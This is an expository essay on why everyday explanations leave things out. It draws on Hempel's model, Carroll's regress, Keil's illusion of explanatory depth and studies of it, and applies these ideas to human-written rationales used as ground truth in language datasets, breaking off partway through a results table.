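# Why everyday explanations are incomplete, and what that means for human-written rationales

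## What a complete explanation would have to contain

An explanation answers a question about why something happened or how something works. *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* (Wilson and Keil, 1998) counts as an explanation any apparently successful attempt to make a thing better understood. This includes a mathematician's proof, a folk account of a disease, and a remark about going out to buy milk. Most everyday explanations are short. "The bread is stale because somebody left the bag open" is a good answer, but it leaves out nearly everything that connects an open bag with stale bread.

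Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what a full explanation would look like. Psychologists later began testing how much people can explain. Keil's best-known finding, the illusion of explanatory depth, is that people think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. The question now has practical importance because researchers who build language software ask people to label texts and write a reason for each label, then treat those reasons as correct answers for a program to learn from. If everyday explanations are incomplete, these written reasons probably are too.

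### Hempel's model and the cracked radiator

To say that something is missing from an explanation, one needs some idea of the whole. The strictest idea on offer is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "having to do with laws"). Carl Hempel set it out in a 1942 article on historical writing, and Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave it a fuller statement. They split an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the fact or event that someone wants explained. The explanans is everything a person brings forward to account for it, and it contains statements of particular conditions, C, and general laws, L. Together they form an argument:

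C₁, C₂, … Cₖ (particular conditions)
L₁, L₂, … Lᵣ (general laws)
therefore E (the explanandum)

Hempel and Oppenheim treat an explanation as an argument from a set of premises, the explanans, to a statement describing the event to be explained. The argument has to meet four requirements: the statement must follow logically from the explanans; the explanans must include general laws, without which the derivation would fail; the explanans must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation; and its sentences must be true. Anyone who had the whole explanans beforehand could therefore have predicted the event. Hempel and Oppenheim used this as a test of everyday explanations, which often fail it. For example, a driver who says that the car turned over because a tyre blew out at speed has not said enough for anyone to have predicted the accident.

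In a simple case the derivation is short. Leach, in *Historical Explanation and Value-Neutrality* (1965), sets out Karl Popper's example of a thread that breaks under a weight. The explanation needs only two laws and two conditions. The first law is that every thread of a certain structure has a characteristic weight, and breaks if anything heavier hangs from it. The second is that the characteristic weight for this structure is one pound. The conditions are that this is a thread of that structure and that the weight on it is two pounds. Together, these imply that the thread breaks.

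Hempel's own example in 1942 was a car radiator that cracks during a cold night, and it takes more. The particular conditions are these:

- The car stood in the street all night.
- Its radiator was made of iron and completely full of water, with the cap screwed on tight.
- The temperature fell from 39°F in the evening to 25°F in the morning (about 4°C to −4°C), at normal air pressure.
- The iron bursts at such and such a pressure.

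The laws are:

- At normal atmospheric pressure, water freezes below 32°F.
- Below 39.2°F, water with no room to expand presses harder on its container as it cools, and harder again when it freezes.
- A quantitative law gives the pressure of the water for each temperature and volume.

As the water cools below 39.2°F, it would expand, but the radiator is full and sealed, so the pressure rises. The pressure rises further when the water freezes, which in the open would add nine per cent to its volume, according to the process-safety organisation CCPS. The quantitative law gives the pressure at 25°F, which is higher than the iron can withstand, and it follows that the radiator cracks. The conclusion depends on each condition. For example, it no longer follows if the radiator is not completely full. *Play it cool all the year*, a 1976 article in the trade magazine *Commercial Motor*, mentions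 that a radiator has spare space in its top tank, which makes damage less likely.

Even Hempel's list is not quite complete. It gives the air temperature but not the water temperature, so the derivation also needs a law about how a radiator loses heat to its surroundings. The list also leaves the bursting pressure and the quantitative law unspecified.

The owner of the car, by contrast, lifts the bonnet in the morning and says "it froze overnight". That is one event from the middle of the derivation. The owner states no law and hints at only one of the four conditions, the cold.

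Hempel's 1942 article is about historians, and he knew that they do not write out derivations either. Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), reports two reasons Hempel gave for why historians leave their laws unstated. Some laws are too familiar to mention. In Popper's example, a historian who explains the 1772 partition of Poland by saying that Poland could not resist Russia, Prussia and Austria together is relying on the law that a vastly outnumbered army never beats one about equally well armed and led. Other laws are left out because nobody can state them precisely enough to fit all the evidence. Hempel coined the term "explanation sketch" for what historians offer in these harder cases, a "more or less vague indication of the laws and initial conditions" that matter, which further research still has to fill out.

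Later, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel distinguished the sketch from the elliptical explanation, in which the speaker omits laws or facts that everyone present takes for granted. "The butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan" is elliptical, and incomplete only in what Hempel calls a "rather harmless sense". The wording alone does not show whether an explanation is elliptical or a sketch. "It froze overnight" is elliptical when said by a physicist who could write out the pressure law, but much closer to a sketch when said by an owner who knows only that cold nights are bad for cars. Hempel conceded that nobody can give firm criteria for telling the two apart, and that one has to judge what the speaker meant and what the speaker assumed was already understood.

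Few philosophers still accept the model as an account of what explanation is. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, an essay on Dray's book from the University of Turku, lists counterexamples, an unclear notion of law, and the observation that people seldom deduce anything when they explain. The model has a deeper problem in history because, as *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) points out, the social sciences have never produced laws from which anyone could derive a war or a revolution. Their generalisations hold for some people some of the time. Dray also showed that insisting on a law anyway adds nothing to the explanation. Suppose a historian writes that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed French interests. Plenty of rulers have harmed their countries and stayed popular, so the law must also include the foreign wars, the persecution of religious minorities and the parasitic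 court. Once it has enough detail that no historian could deny it, it covers little besides Louis's France and only repeats what the historian had already said.

The model is still useful as a standard for judging explanations, which is closer to what Hempel wanted from it. He compared it with the logician's strict concept of proof. Working mathematicians skip steps all the time, and the strict concept lets a reader see which steps they skipped and whether the omission matters. The model cannot show whether an explanation satisfied anybody. Hempel retells a newspaper story about a man whose house went cold in winter whenever he watched television. The set stood directly under the thermostat, warmed it, and so shut off the heating. That explanation gave the man what he wanted, even though it is full of gaps by the model's standard.

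### Four meanings of "incomplete"

"It froze overnight" is less complete than the radiator derivation, but people can mean other things when they call an explanation incomplete. They may be making any of four complaints, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

A speaker may have left out a premise, so that the conclusion does not follow until one adds "the radiator was full" and a few similar sentences. When the speaker omits the premise because the audience can be expected to supply it, the argument is an enthymeme. A missing premise is the easiest gap to check for, since one can add it and see whether the conclusion follows.

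An explanation can also lack depth, even when its argument is valid. Suppose we argue that an engine started because the driver turned the key, and that turning the key of a working car always starts the engine. No premise is missing, but Wilson and Keil observe that few people who can make that prediction could explain in any detail why it comes true. Most would say little more than that the switch somehow connects to the battery and the engine. They don't know the mechanism, meaning the parts of the thing and how those parts interact to produce what it does. Someone who knows the mechanism can also predict other things, such as what will happen if a part of the engine breaks or the temperature drops sharply.

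"It froze" is shallow in the same way, because it leaves out how freezing splits the pipe. In the copper water pipes of buildings, according to Leane's *Forensic Engineering Research and Testing of Building Copper Tube Water Piping System*, a plug of ice seals off a stretch of pipe, and as the plug grows, it raises the pressure in the part beyond it. Most people would probably guess instead that the ice pushes the pipe apart. Someone who says only that the pipe froze could believe either account, or have neither in mind.

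An explanation can also lack a contrast, meaning that it would account for a different event just as well. Hempel called such accounts partial explanations and took his example from Freud. Back from holiday in September and short of patients, Freud found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes under the correct September date. A patient had announced her arrival for October 20th, and Freud attributed the slip to a wish that the day had already come. If he had that wish, and if it is a law that slips of the pen express strong wishes, it follows that he would make some slip expressing the wish, but not that he would write that particular date in that place. Adding the unstated law does not close this gap, which is why Hempel thought it more serious than an ellipsis.

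"It froze overnight" would explain a cracked cylinder block equally well, so it doesn't explain why the radiator failed instead. Commercial Motor warns that when water freezes in an engine, the block is likely to crack, and that the radiator is at less risk because it holds less water and has room for expansion.

The last complaint is that an explanation leaves out how the speaker came to believe it, an omission we can call the missing route. An owner who says "it froze" may have seen ice on the windscreen, heard it from a mechanic, or remembered the same thing happening to a neighbour. The explanation includes none of this, and neither would Hempel's derivation, because it is about the radiator. The omission hardly matters if the listener only wants to know why the radiator cracked. It matters a great deal when a listener wants to know how the speaker's mind worked, because even a true and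 fully derived account of the crack would not help with that.

### Rationales in language datasets

In natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, a rationale is the reason an annotator records for a label. Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, lists three ways researchers hope to use rationales: to give models extra material to learn from, to train models to explain their own predictions, and to score the explanations that models produce. Scoring a model against rationales treats them as ground truth, meaning data assumed to be correct, and Tan doubts that they can serve that purpose.

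Many rationales belong to a task called natural language inference. The annotator, or the model, gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a dataset of such pairs with written explanations. Tan reprints this item from it:

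- Premise: "Men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival."
- Hypothesis: "Men are attending a festival."
- Explanation: "The men are attending the festival."

The label that fits is entailment, but the explanation only restates the hypothesis. Deriving the label would take at least three more premises: that men in green hats are men, that a gay pride festival is a festival, and that people who appear to be attending something are attending it. Only the last is open to doubt, and because appearances can mislead, it decides between entailment and neutral. The annotator doesn't mention it. The explanation therefore leaves out both the premises and the reason for choosing entailment over neutral. It also leaves out how the annotator reached the label, which may have been by picturing the scene or just by noticing that the hypothesis is the premise with some words removed. However,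 hardly anyone who reads the two sentences needs any of this explained, and a person asked to explain it might reasonably be unsure what to write.

The green hats explanation is a free-text explanation, which the annotator writes in their own words. The other common form of rationale is the highlight, for which the annotator marks the words or sentences of the input that support the label. Tan shows both for a fact-checking item. The claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. One sentence of the text introduces the album, and another gives its release date, referring to the album as "it". A highlight only marks these two sentences. Tan's example of a free-text explanation adds that "it" refers to the album and that the date modifies "released", from which the year follows. This is much fuller, though Tan notes that it still does not define a year, mention that 1997 is one, or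 state any rule of logic.

A highlight therefore leaves out the step from the evidence to the label, which free text can at least attempt. Tan even says that evidence alone does not explain. Highlights also tend to miss the contrast. If a film review praises the acting and complains about the plot, its label depends on which outweighs the other. But researchers often ask annotators to mark only the words that support the label they chose. In a positive review, the complaints about the plot then go unmarked, so the highlights do not show why the label was in question.

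This leaves open why ordinary explanations have these gaps and whether the gaps make human-written rationales unsuitable as ground truth. The gaps may be unavoidable in any explanation, people may not know enough to fill them, or speakers may leave out what their listeners can supply.

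## The view that no explanation can be complete

One view is that everyday explanations have gaps because all explanations do. On this view, the car owner who says "it froze overnight" leaves things out because nobody, not even a physicist with plenty of time, could include everything. Philosophers have given several arguments for this view, which support different conclusions.

### Endless aspects and endless causes

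Hempel points out that an event such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 has infinitely many aspects. A full description would include the path of the lava, its temperature and pressure at every point, what happened to every person and animal in Pompeii and Herculaneum, and even everything people have since written about the eruption. Nobody could finish describing such an event, so a complete explanation is impossible too. The same is true of a cracked radiator, because the crack has an exact shape, opened at an exact moment, and made a particular sound.

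Hempel concluded from this that it makes no sense to ask for an explanation of a whole event, not that every explanation is incomplete. People can only ask why a particular statement is true, for example why the eruption killed more than a thousand people in Pompeii. An explanation of that is complete, in Hempel's sense, if the statement follows from the laws and conditions. He gives the example of a copper rod that someone heats and stretches at the same time. Either the heating or the stretching alone is enough to explain why the rod got longer, but not why it got longer by a certain amount, because that depends on both.

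The laws and conditions in an explanation have explanations of their own. If frost cracked a radiator, one can ask what caused the frost, and then what caused that. Hempel uses the term "explanatory closure" for an account that explains every fact and law it mentions. He says nobody can achieve it, because it would require an infinite regress, and that anyone who looks for it misunderstands what explanation is. Scientists have to stop somewhere, usually at the most fundamental laws they know, which they can test but not yet explain. Children often notice the regress. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes a five-year-old who said she knew how she was born and how her mother was born, and then asked how the first person was born.

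Many causes also act together to produce a single event. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has causes too, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless, and those are also causes of the crash. There are also always further steps between these causes and the crash. The corner and the other car caused a swerve, the swerve on ice with a bald tyre caused a skid, and the driver then braked, which made things worse. All of that happened in about a second, which could be divided further. Lewis thinks the only open question is whether such histories are "infinite or merely enormous".

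John Mackie's 1965 definition of a cause gives another reason why naming a cause always leaves something out. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) relies on it to argue that causal explanations are always complex. According to Mackie, a cause is one part of a larger condition that is enough to produce the effect. Neither that part nor the rest of the condition could produce the effect alone, though some other condition might have. In the radiator example, frost alone does not crack a radiator, but frost, a full radiator, a tight cap and iron of limited strength together do. The other three would not have cracked it without the frost. A collision could also have cracked it. "It froze overnight" therefore names only one part of a condition that was enough to crack the radiator.

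Mackie's definition shows that one cause is never a complete explanation, but it doesn't show that the full condition is too long to state. The condition would have to exclude everything that might have prevented the crack, such as a heater under the bonnet or a warm grating under the car, and the list has no obvious end. But the owner could exclude all of these at once by adding that nothing else warmed the water.

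Korman and Khemlani's *How people detect incomplete explanations* reports Nicholas Rescher's argument that, because human minds are finite, we should not judge whether an explanation is adequate by whether it is complete. This conclusion is sensible if completeness means covering all of an event's aspects or causes, but less convincing if it means adding the two or three premises that would make a short argument valid, which a finite mind can easily do.

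### Carroll's regress of inference

All of these arguments depend on the world being complicated. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, found a regress that starts from only two premises. The Tortoise picks a step from Euclid's geometry:

A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
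Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles tries three times:

1. He asks the Tortoise to accept C, which is that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C down. But the Tortoise has now accepted A, B and C, and it still has not accepted Z.
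2. Achilles replies that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" statement, and asks him to write it down as D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It accepts D too, but not Z.
3. Achilles insists that it now has no choice. The Tortoise has him write that down as well, as E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

Achilles adds each premise to connect the earlier ones to Z, but the new premise needs connecting as well. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles and the Tortoise have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects several million more. Nobody published a reply while Carroll was alive, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction, also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

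A listener could do the same to Hempel's radiator derivation by granting every condition and law and then asking why the crack follows. In 1903, Bertrand Russell answered by distinguishing between one statement implying another and a person drawing the conclusion. A and B imply Z before Achilles writes anything down, so C fills no gap in the argument. The Tortoise lacks the willingness to draw the conclusion, and no extra premise can supply it. Every explanation therefore relies on the listener's ability to reason, and adding another sentence to the explanation can't provide that ability.

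### Lewis and Railton on giving part of the story

Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, so people can explain events even if nobody can convey the whole history. Explaining usually means naming one or more causes, but the information can be much vaguer. If someone asks why a CIA agent was there when a head of state dropped dead, "just coincidence" is an explanation, because the listener learns that the recent history includes no plot. Even a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" (a power to cause sleep) gives a little information, by ruling out the possibility that opium does nothing and the merchants secretly give each customer a real sleeping drug.

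Lewis calls the whole truth about an event's causal history "the whole explanation", but he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know it or pass it on. "It froze overnight" gives a small part of that history and is still a real explanation.

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, has a similar view but gives more detail about what a complete explanation would contain. His "ideal explanatory text" for an event would describe every link in the network of causes that led to it, the mechanisms at each level, and the laws that govern each link. It would also derive those laws from deeper theory. The text would be infinitely long if time has no beginning or can be divided endlessly. On his account, a remark explains an event to the extent that it would help someone who does not know the text work out what it contains.

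On this view, explaining is a matter of degree. Suppose a Geiger counter, which detects radiation, clicks near a rock, and someone explains that the rock contains uranium. The remark gives one central feature of the ideal text but leaves out how uranium decays and how the counter works. A physics textbook gives much more of the text. Railton admits that he has no good measure of how much information a remark gives. By his definition, even the remark that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long would explain something, so he puts remarks like that at the bottom of the scale.

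Railton argues that scientists want to be able to produce any part of an ideal text on request, and that they divide this work among themselves. He doesn't think anyone is trying to write the whole text. For example, a chemist may not care how a substance came to exist, but a cosmologist does, and a geologist can say how it spread over the earth's surface.

An unanswered question does not prove that an explanation omits something from the ideal text. Physicists can calculate the probability that a uranium atom decays in a given period. If decay is a matter of chance, as the dominant reading of quantum mechanics has it, there is no reason why one atom decayed and an identical one did not. An account that gives only the probability does not explain why one atom decayed and not the other, but Railton says that is because there is nothing more to know.

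### What an explanation can be complete relative to

The other response is to say what an explanation should be complete for. On Bas van Fraassen's account, an explanation answers a why-question, which includes a contrast and some idea of what counts as relevant. "Why did the radiator crack, when it survived last winter?" may need only the answer that last night was much colder. "Why did the radiator crack and not the engine block?" needs a different answer. Once the question is fixed, the answer can be complete even though it leaves out most of the causal history.

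This risks making completeness too easy to achieve. If the person asking decides what is relevant, then an astrologer who asks an astrological question can get a complete answer from the position of the planets. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, report this kind of objection from Wesley Salmon, who argued that an account based only on the people and the context cannot include objective relations of relevance. Salmon suggested that Railton's ideal text could provide them. The listener would then choose a part of the text by asking a question, but what that part contains would depend on the world. This seems right, and it means that van Fraassen's and Railton's ideas work better together.

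In mathematics, a proof can be complete relative to a formal system, which is a fixed list of axioms and rules for getting from one line to the next. Carroll's argument would look like this:

1. A (premise)
2. B (premise)
3. If A and B, then Z (premise)
4. A and B (from lines 1 and 2, by the rule for "and")
5. Z (from lines 3 and 4, by the rule for "if")

The Tortoise's D never appears because the step to line 5 uses a rule, and the system does not require anyone to write its rules as premises. A computer can check each line against the list of rules, and if every line passes, the proof has no gaps. This completeness holds only within the system, since someone could still ask why we should accept the rules. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the proof. Shiffrin and colleagues mention "non-surveyable" proofs, which no human mathematician could feasibly check.

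Most everyday explanations are about how things work, and Carl Craver and David Kaplan offer a third standard for these in *Are More Details Better?* They argue that more details improve an explanation of a mechanism only if they are relevant, meaning that they make a difference to what one wants to explain. A complete explanation would include all the relevant factors and nothing else. For the cracked radiator, the tight cap is relevant because a loose one might have let the water expand. The explanation can leave out the colour of the car and still be complete, because the colour made no difference to the crack.

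Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, make a related point about monarch butterflies, which take four generations to complete a migration of thousands of miles. Some scientists study the molecules behind the butterflies' sense of direction. But migrating is something a butterfly does, not its molecules, so an account of the molecules explains what makes migration possible rather than the migration itself. Adding it to an account of the migration does not automatically make that account deeper.

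Craver and Kaplan's standard removes much of the endless detail in Hempel's Vesuvius example. It gives a reason for leaving most facts out and lets a critic say which omission matters. Complete explanations would still be long, because many things can make a difference to whether a radiator cracks.

### The 2026 exchange about science

The question came up again in April 2026, when the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the essay by Shiffrin and colleagues, followed by replies until September. Shiffrin and colleagues extend Keil's work on ordinary people to scientists, arguing that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. They list nine kinds of illusion, including the illusion of explanatory depth and the belief that a model that predicts well must also explain. Isaac Newton, for example, once calculated correctly which of three dice outcomes was most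 likely, but his explanation in words would have given wrong answers for slightly different dice problems.

Their main example is linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, which most scientists use and think they understand. One of the traps they describe is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern reverses when one combines groups. They illustrate it with Canadian figures from the 1970s for the average number of children per family:

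| Language at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

French-speaking families were on average larger than English-speaking families both in Quebec and outside it, but smaller in Canada as a whole. This is because 85.3% of French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families were smaller, compared with 6.1% of English-speaking families.

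Shiffrin and colleagues take examples like this as evidence that even simple methods are hard to understand fully. Kellen and Spektor disagree. They think the regional and national figures are answers to different questions, and that people get confused because they expect both questions to have the same answer. Koralus, Wang-Mascianica and Ragni (2026), in *The Scope of Inquiry and the Illusions of Low Expectations*, trace many of the illusions to an unclear background question rather than to overconfidence alone. If so, the mistake has little to do with infinite complexity, and people can correct it by saying which question they are asking.

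Several replies ask what standard the essay holds scientists to. Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, cannot tell whether an "illusion" is a departure from the true explanation or from the true level of uncertainty. Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *What Understanding Is For*, object that if partial understanding means not knowing all the causes, then no scientist could avoid the charge. They would ask only whether someone understands well enough for a given purpose. They mention a study in which researchers had complete access to the workings of a microprocessor and still could not give a satisfying account of it.

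Heck agrees with Shiffrin and colleagues that all explanations are incomplete, but he draws the opposite conclusion about the word "illusion". He argues that if every explanation is incomplete and may turn out to be wrong, being incomplete or partly wrong cannot be enough to make one an illusion. He would keep the word for when scientists ignore evidence against their explanations or do not realise how limited those explanations are. *Don't forget the world outside the lab* (Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that would qualify, in which researchers overestimate how far their results apply outside the laboratory.

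Heck's position is a form of falsificationism, Karl Popper's view that evidence can show a theory to be wrong but never prove it right. On this view, all explanations are provisional, and scientists should look for where theirs fail. He recommends writing hypotheses down before seeing the data and stating theories as equations, partly because this exposes hidden assumptions and missing steps in the reasoning.

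Heck is right about the word "illusion." A person has an illusion of understanding only if they think they understand more than they do. Shiffrin and colleagues write that illusions are inevitable in a universe that is infinitely complex, or nearly so, but complexity only makes incomplete understanding inevitable. Their essay describes aircraft wing designers who admit that they cannot fully explain why their models work. The designers' understanding is incomplete, but as far as they admit this, they have no illusion about it. Shiffrin and colleagues also concede that it is hard to say whether scientists know when their understanding is an illusion.

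But Heck treats falsity and incompleteness as one problem. Falsificationism is about whether an explanation might be false, and an explanation such as "It froze overnight" can be true and still have gaps. His remedies also suggest that many gaps are avoidable, since there would be little point in exposing a missing step if nobody could fill it in.

### What "necessarily" does not explain

Explanations are necessarily incomplete if a complete one has to cover every aspect of an event, include all of its causes, or give a reason for every law and rule it uses. But it does not follow that any particular premise had to be missing, so this kind of incompleteness does not explain why a specific premise was left out.

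The car owner could have quickly added "and the radiator was full". The annotator who explained the sentence about men in green hats could have added that people who appear to be attending a festival usually are. Neither addition requires an infinite text. It would be unreasonable to ask annotators for a complete explanation in Lewis's or Railton's sense, but it may be reasonable to ask for the premises that lead from a sentence to its label.

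The arguments also apply equally to every explanation, so we cannot use them to explain why some explanations have more gaps than others. A physicist can say much more about the radiator than its owner can, and will probably say less to a colleague than to a child. The causal history of the crack is equally long in each case. Speakers have to choose what to mention because that history is so long, but its length doesn't explain what they choose.

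Railton lists some reasons people give less than the full explanation. The listeners may already know too much, or too little to follow, or they may be bored or in a hurry. The relevant laws may be unknown, or the speaker "may simply not know enough". These reasons concern what the speaker knows and what the listener needs, and have nothing to do with infinity. Either kind could be why the owner did not mention that the radiator was full.

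## The view that people lack the knowledge to fill the gaps

The simplest reason people leave a step out of an explanation is that they don't know it. The psychologist Frank Keil has argued since the 1990s that this is the usual reason. On his view, the car owner stops at "it froze overnight" because they know little more. Keil also argues that people overestimate how much they could explain and usually find this out only when they try.

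### Prediction, understanding, explanation and theory

Wilson and Keil compare explaining with predicting, understanding and having a theory. They rank the four by how much knowledge each requires, with prediction requiring the least and theory the most.

People may be able to predict something without understanding it. They know that a red sky at night is a sign of good weather, or that high tides come about thirteen hours apart, without knowing why. Someone may know that printing from a certain program crashes the computer and know nothing else about the problem.

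Understanding something includes some sense of how and why it happens, but people often cannot put that sense into words. Most adults know how to tie their shoes but would struggle to explain how they do it. World-class athletes can make poor coaches for the same reason. To explain something, a person has to make this understanding explicit, for a listener or in their own thoughts.

A theory is broader than an explanation and connects many phenomena in one systematic account, but it doesn't have to cover everything. For example, a theory of how the agent of mad cow disease works can leave out particle physics.

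The ranking doesn't always hold, because people can often explain events they could not have predicted. A swordfishing crew may have no idea what price their catch will fetch, but once back in port they can easily explain that the price fell because another boat, halfway around the world, had just landed a huge cargo. A short explanation can therefore make sense of an event even when it would have been little use for predicting it. This doesn't refute Hempel's claim that a full explanation would have allowed a prediction, since the crew could have predicted the fall if they had known about the other boat.

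Wilson and Keil's main claim is that everyday explanations run out after a few questions, which they call the "shallows" of explanation. Car owners, for example, soon get stuck when they try to say why turning the key starts the engine. A shallow explanation can still be useful. If a new driver hears that turning the key sends energy from the battery to a starter motor, which turns the engine over, they learn something they can use when the car won't start.

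People's understanding of a mechanism can be shallow in two ways. Some people know one level of the mechanism well but nothing about the levels above or below. For instance, they can describe the gears and blades of an electric blender, but not how electromagnetism drives the motor or what happens to the chemical bonds in the food. Others have large gaps at the main level. Most people have such gaps when they try to explain how a gyroscope moves, even if they know a good deal about some of the parts.

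When Wilson and Keil wrote, many psychologists credited even infants and young children with "theories" of physics or biology. For example, infants look longer at objects that seem to pass through each other, and four-year-olds expect living things to behave differently from other things. Wilson and Keil thought such results supported a much weaker claim, because people who had theories could answer several more follow-up questions than people actually can. They use the term "theoretical abyss" for the gap between ordinary explanations and the knowledge that deeper ones would need.

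### How people manage with so little

In a 2006 review of research on explanation, Keil called explanations "necessarily incomplete". Endless causes have only a small part in Keil's account, although Heck cites Keil in support of one of the arguments from endless causes. Wilson and Keil say that the possible depth of an explanation is close to infinite for many natural phenomena, and conclude that it is sensible for people to carry only coarse knowledge. They do not use this depth to explain where people stop.

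*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes how coarse this knowledge is. Keil uses "folk science" to mean the ways people make sense of the natural and artificial world without formal teaching. When asked about cylinder locks, flush toilets or bicycles, people may name only one or two correct components, and may connect even those wrongly. They also hold inconsistent beliefs. For example, an adult can think that each species has a fixed essence and also have some idea of evolution. A child may insist that all birds fly and that a penguin is a bird, and then say with certainty that penguins can't fly.

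The penguin case is worse than a gap. Adding the missing information would repair a gap, but this child's explanation will become less coherent as the child says more about birds.

Keil thinks scientists are in a similar position, though their knowledge is much more detailed. Psychologists who watched scientists work in laboratories found that they gloss over details they do not know, follow hunches and rely on loose analogies. Scientists still make major discoveries, but they are not "deductive nomological machines" who set out laws and derive the consequences.

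Part of the reason is that scientists know when to rely on one another. Most psychologists who use brain scans have only a modest grasp of how the scanner's signals become an image, so they trust the physicists and programmers who know more. Those experts rely on others in turn, forming what Keil calls chains of deference. Scientists also have to judge whom to defer to and when. A brain researcher will ignore an astrologer's views on how the planets affect the brain, and a cell biologist does not need an expert to say whether a cell is moving.

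Ordinary people do much the same, according to Wilson and Keil, who call this spread of knowledge over many people the division of cognitive labour. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's account of language. Most people know water as a clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain, and only experts know its molecular structure. Everyone can still talk about water because the experts exist. In the same way, a car owner can say "it froze" and rely on physicists to know how temperature relates to pressure.

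For this to work, people need some idea of which experts know what. Wilson and Keil suggest that people have "modes of construal", which are rough expectations about what a good explanation in each area looks like. For example, people expect colour to matter more in explaining an animal than in explaining a tool, and look for intentions behind a person's actions but not behind an earthquake. These expectations let them reject some explanations and choose whom to ask without knowing the mechanism.

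Such expectations start early. In one experiment from Keil's laboratory, preschoolers heard that Bill knows all about why magnets stick together and that John knows all about why a china lamp breaks when it falls. The experimenters then asked who would know more about why television screens go fuzzy in thunderstorms. The children tended to pick Bill, although they almost certainly knew nothing about how magnets or televisions work.

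Adults also notice how complicated a mechanism is. In five preregistered experiments with 780 adults, Boger and Keil (2024) found that the complexity of an object's mechanism affects what people attend to and remember, and what they say about the object. People need far less knowledge to recognize that something is complicated than to explain it, and recognizing this helps them decide whether to call a mechanic.

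### Rozenblit and Keil's twelve studies

Wilson and Keil mention early results from experiments on how well people judge their own explanations. College students often claimed they could explain every step in how a toilet, a contact lens or a bicycle's gear-changer works. When they tried, many left out critical parts of the mechanism. Leonid Rozenblit and Keil published the full research in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* in 2002 and called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

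Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, setting out a causal chain that connected the steps.
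4. They answered a question about each item that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the original scale.

Rozenblit and Keil measured the illusion by how far participants' ratings of their own understanding fell after they explained the items, though researchers dispute what the fall measures. Ratings fell in the first six studies, which established the effect. Johnson and colleagues later calculated the size of the fall from the results of Studies 2 and 3. Gaviria and Corredor report that figure as 0.49 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium effect. A fall of that size would take an average participant down to roughly the 31st percentile of the first ratings.

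Participants might have been careless the first time because they didn't know anyone would check. Rozenblit and Keil tested this by warning some participants that a test would follow. Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post that quotes the paper, reports that the warning made the fall smaller but did not remove it. Carelessness seems to account for only some of the effect.

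To test whether people overrate everything they know, Studies 7 to 10 compared explanations with other kinds of knowledge, including facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. According to Gaviria and Corredor, people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than any of these. They overrated their grasp of natural phenomena as well as devices.

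This contrast is one of degree, at least for facts. In the passages Skeptophilia quotes, people's ratings of their own knowledge also fell for capital cities, though by less. Some later summaries overstate the contrast by saying that the illusion does not occur at all with facts.

Children have the illusion too, as Candice Mills and Keil reported in 2004. Wilson and Keil describe an experiment that may help explain why it starts so young. Some four-year-olds learned what some Japanese counting words mean, while others learned to count in Japanese. Those who learned to count were much more likely to realise that they had just learned it. Those who learned the meanings claimed that they had known them before, and often that they had always known them. Children of that age evidently have trouble keeping track of where their knowledge comes from.

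### Later tests of the effect

Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, ran three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total to test whether feeling powerful makes the illusion stronger. They found almost no effect, and their results are more useful as a test of the illusion itself. In the first study, some participants explained devices (a zip, a sewing machine and a tachometer) and others explained procedures (tying a tie, cooking pasta and driving from Bamberg to Nuremberg). Participants in the other two studies explained only devices.

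Five trained students also scored each written explanation on the same scale the participants used, where 1 means knowing almost nothing, 4 a moderate amount and 7 almost everything. The table gives the average ratings, with ranges where Körner and colleagues report two groups separately.

| Study | Participants | Before explaining | After explaining | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, devices | 82 | 2.5–2.6 | 2.1–2.3 | 2.1–2.5 |
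| 1, procedures | 81 | 4.2–4.4 | 4.2–4.3 | 3.9–4.2 |
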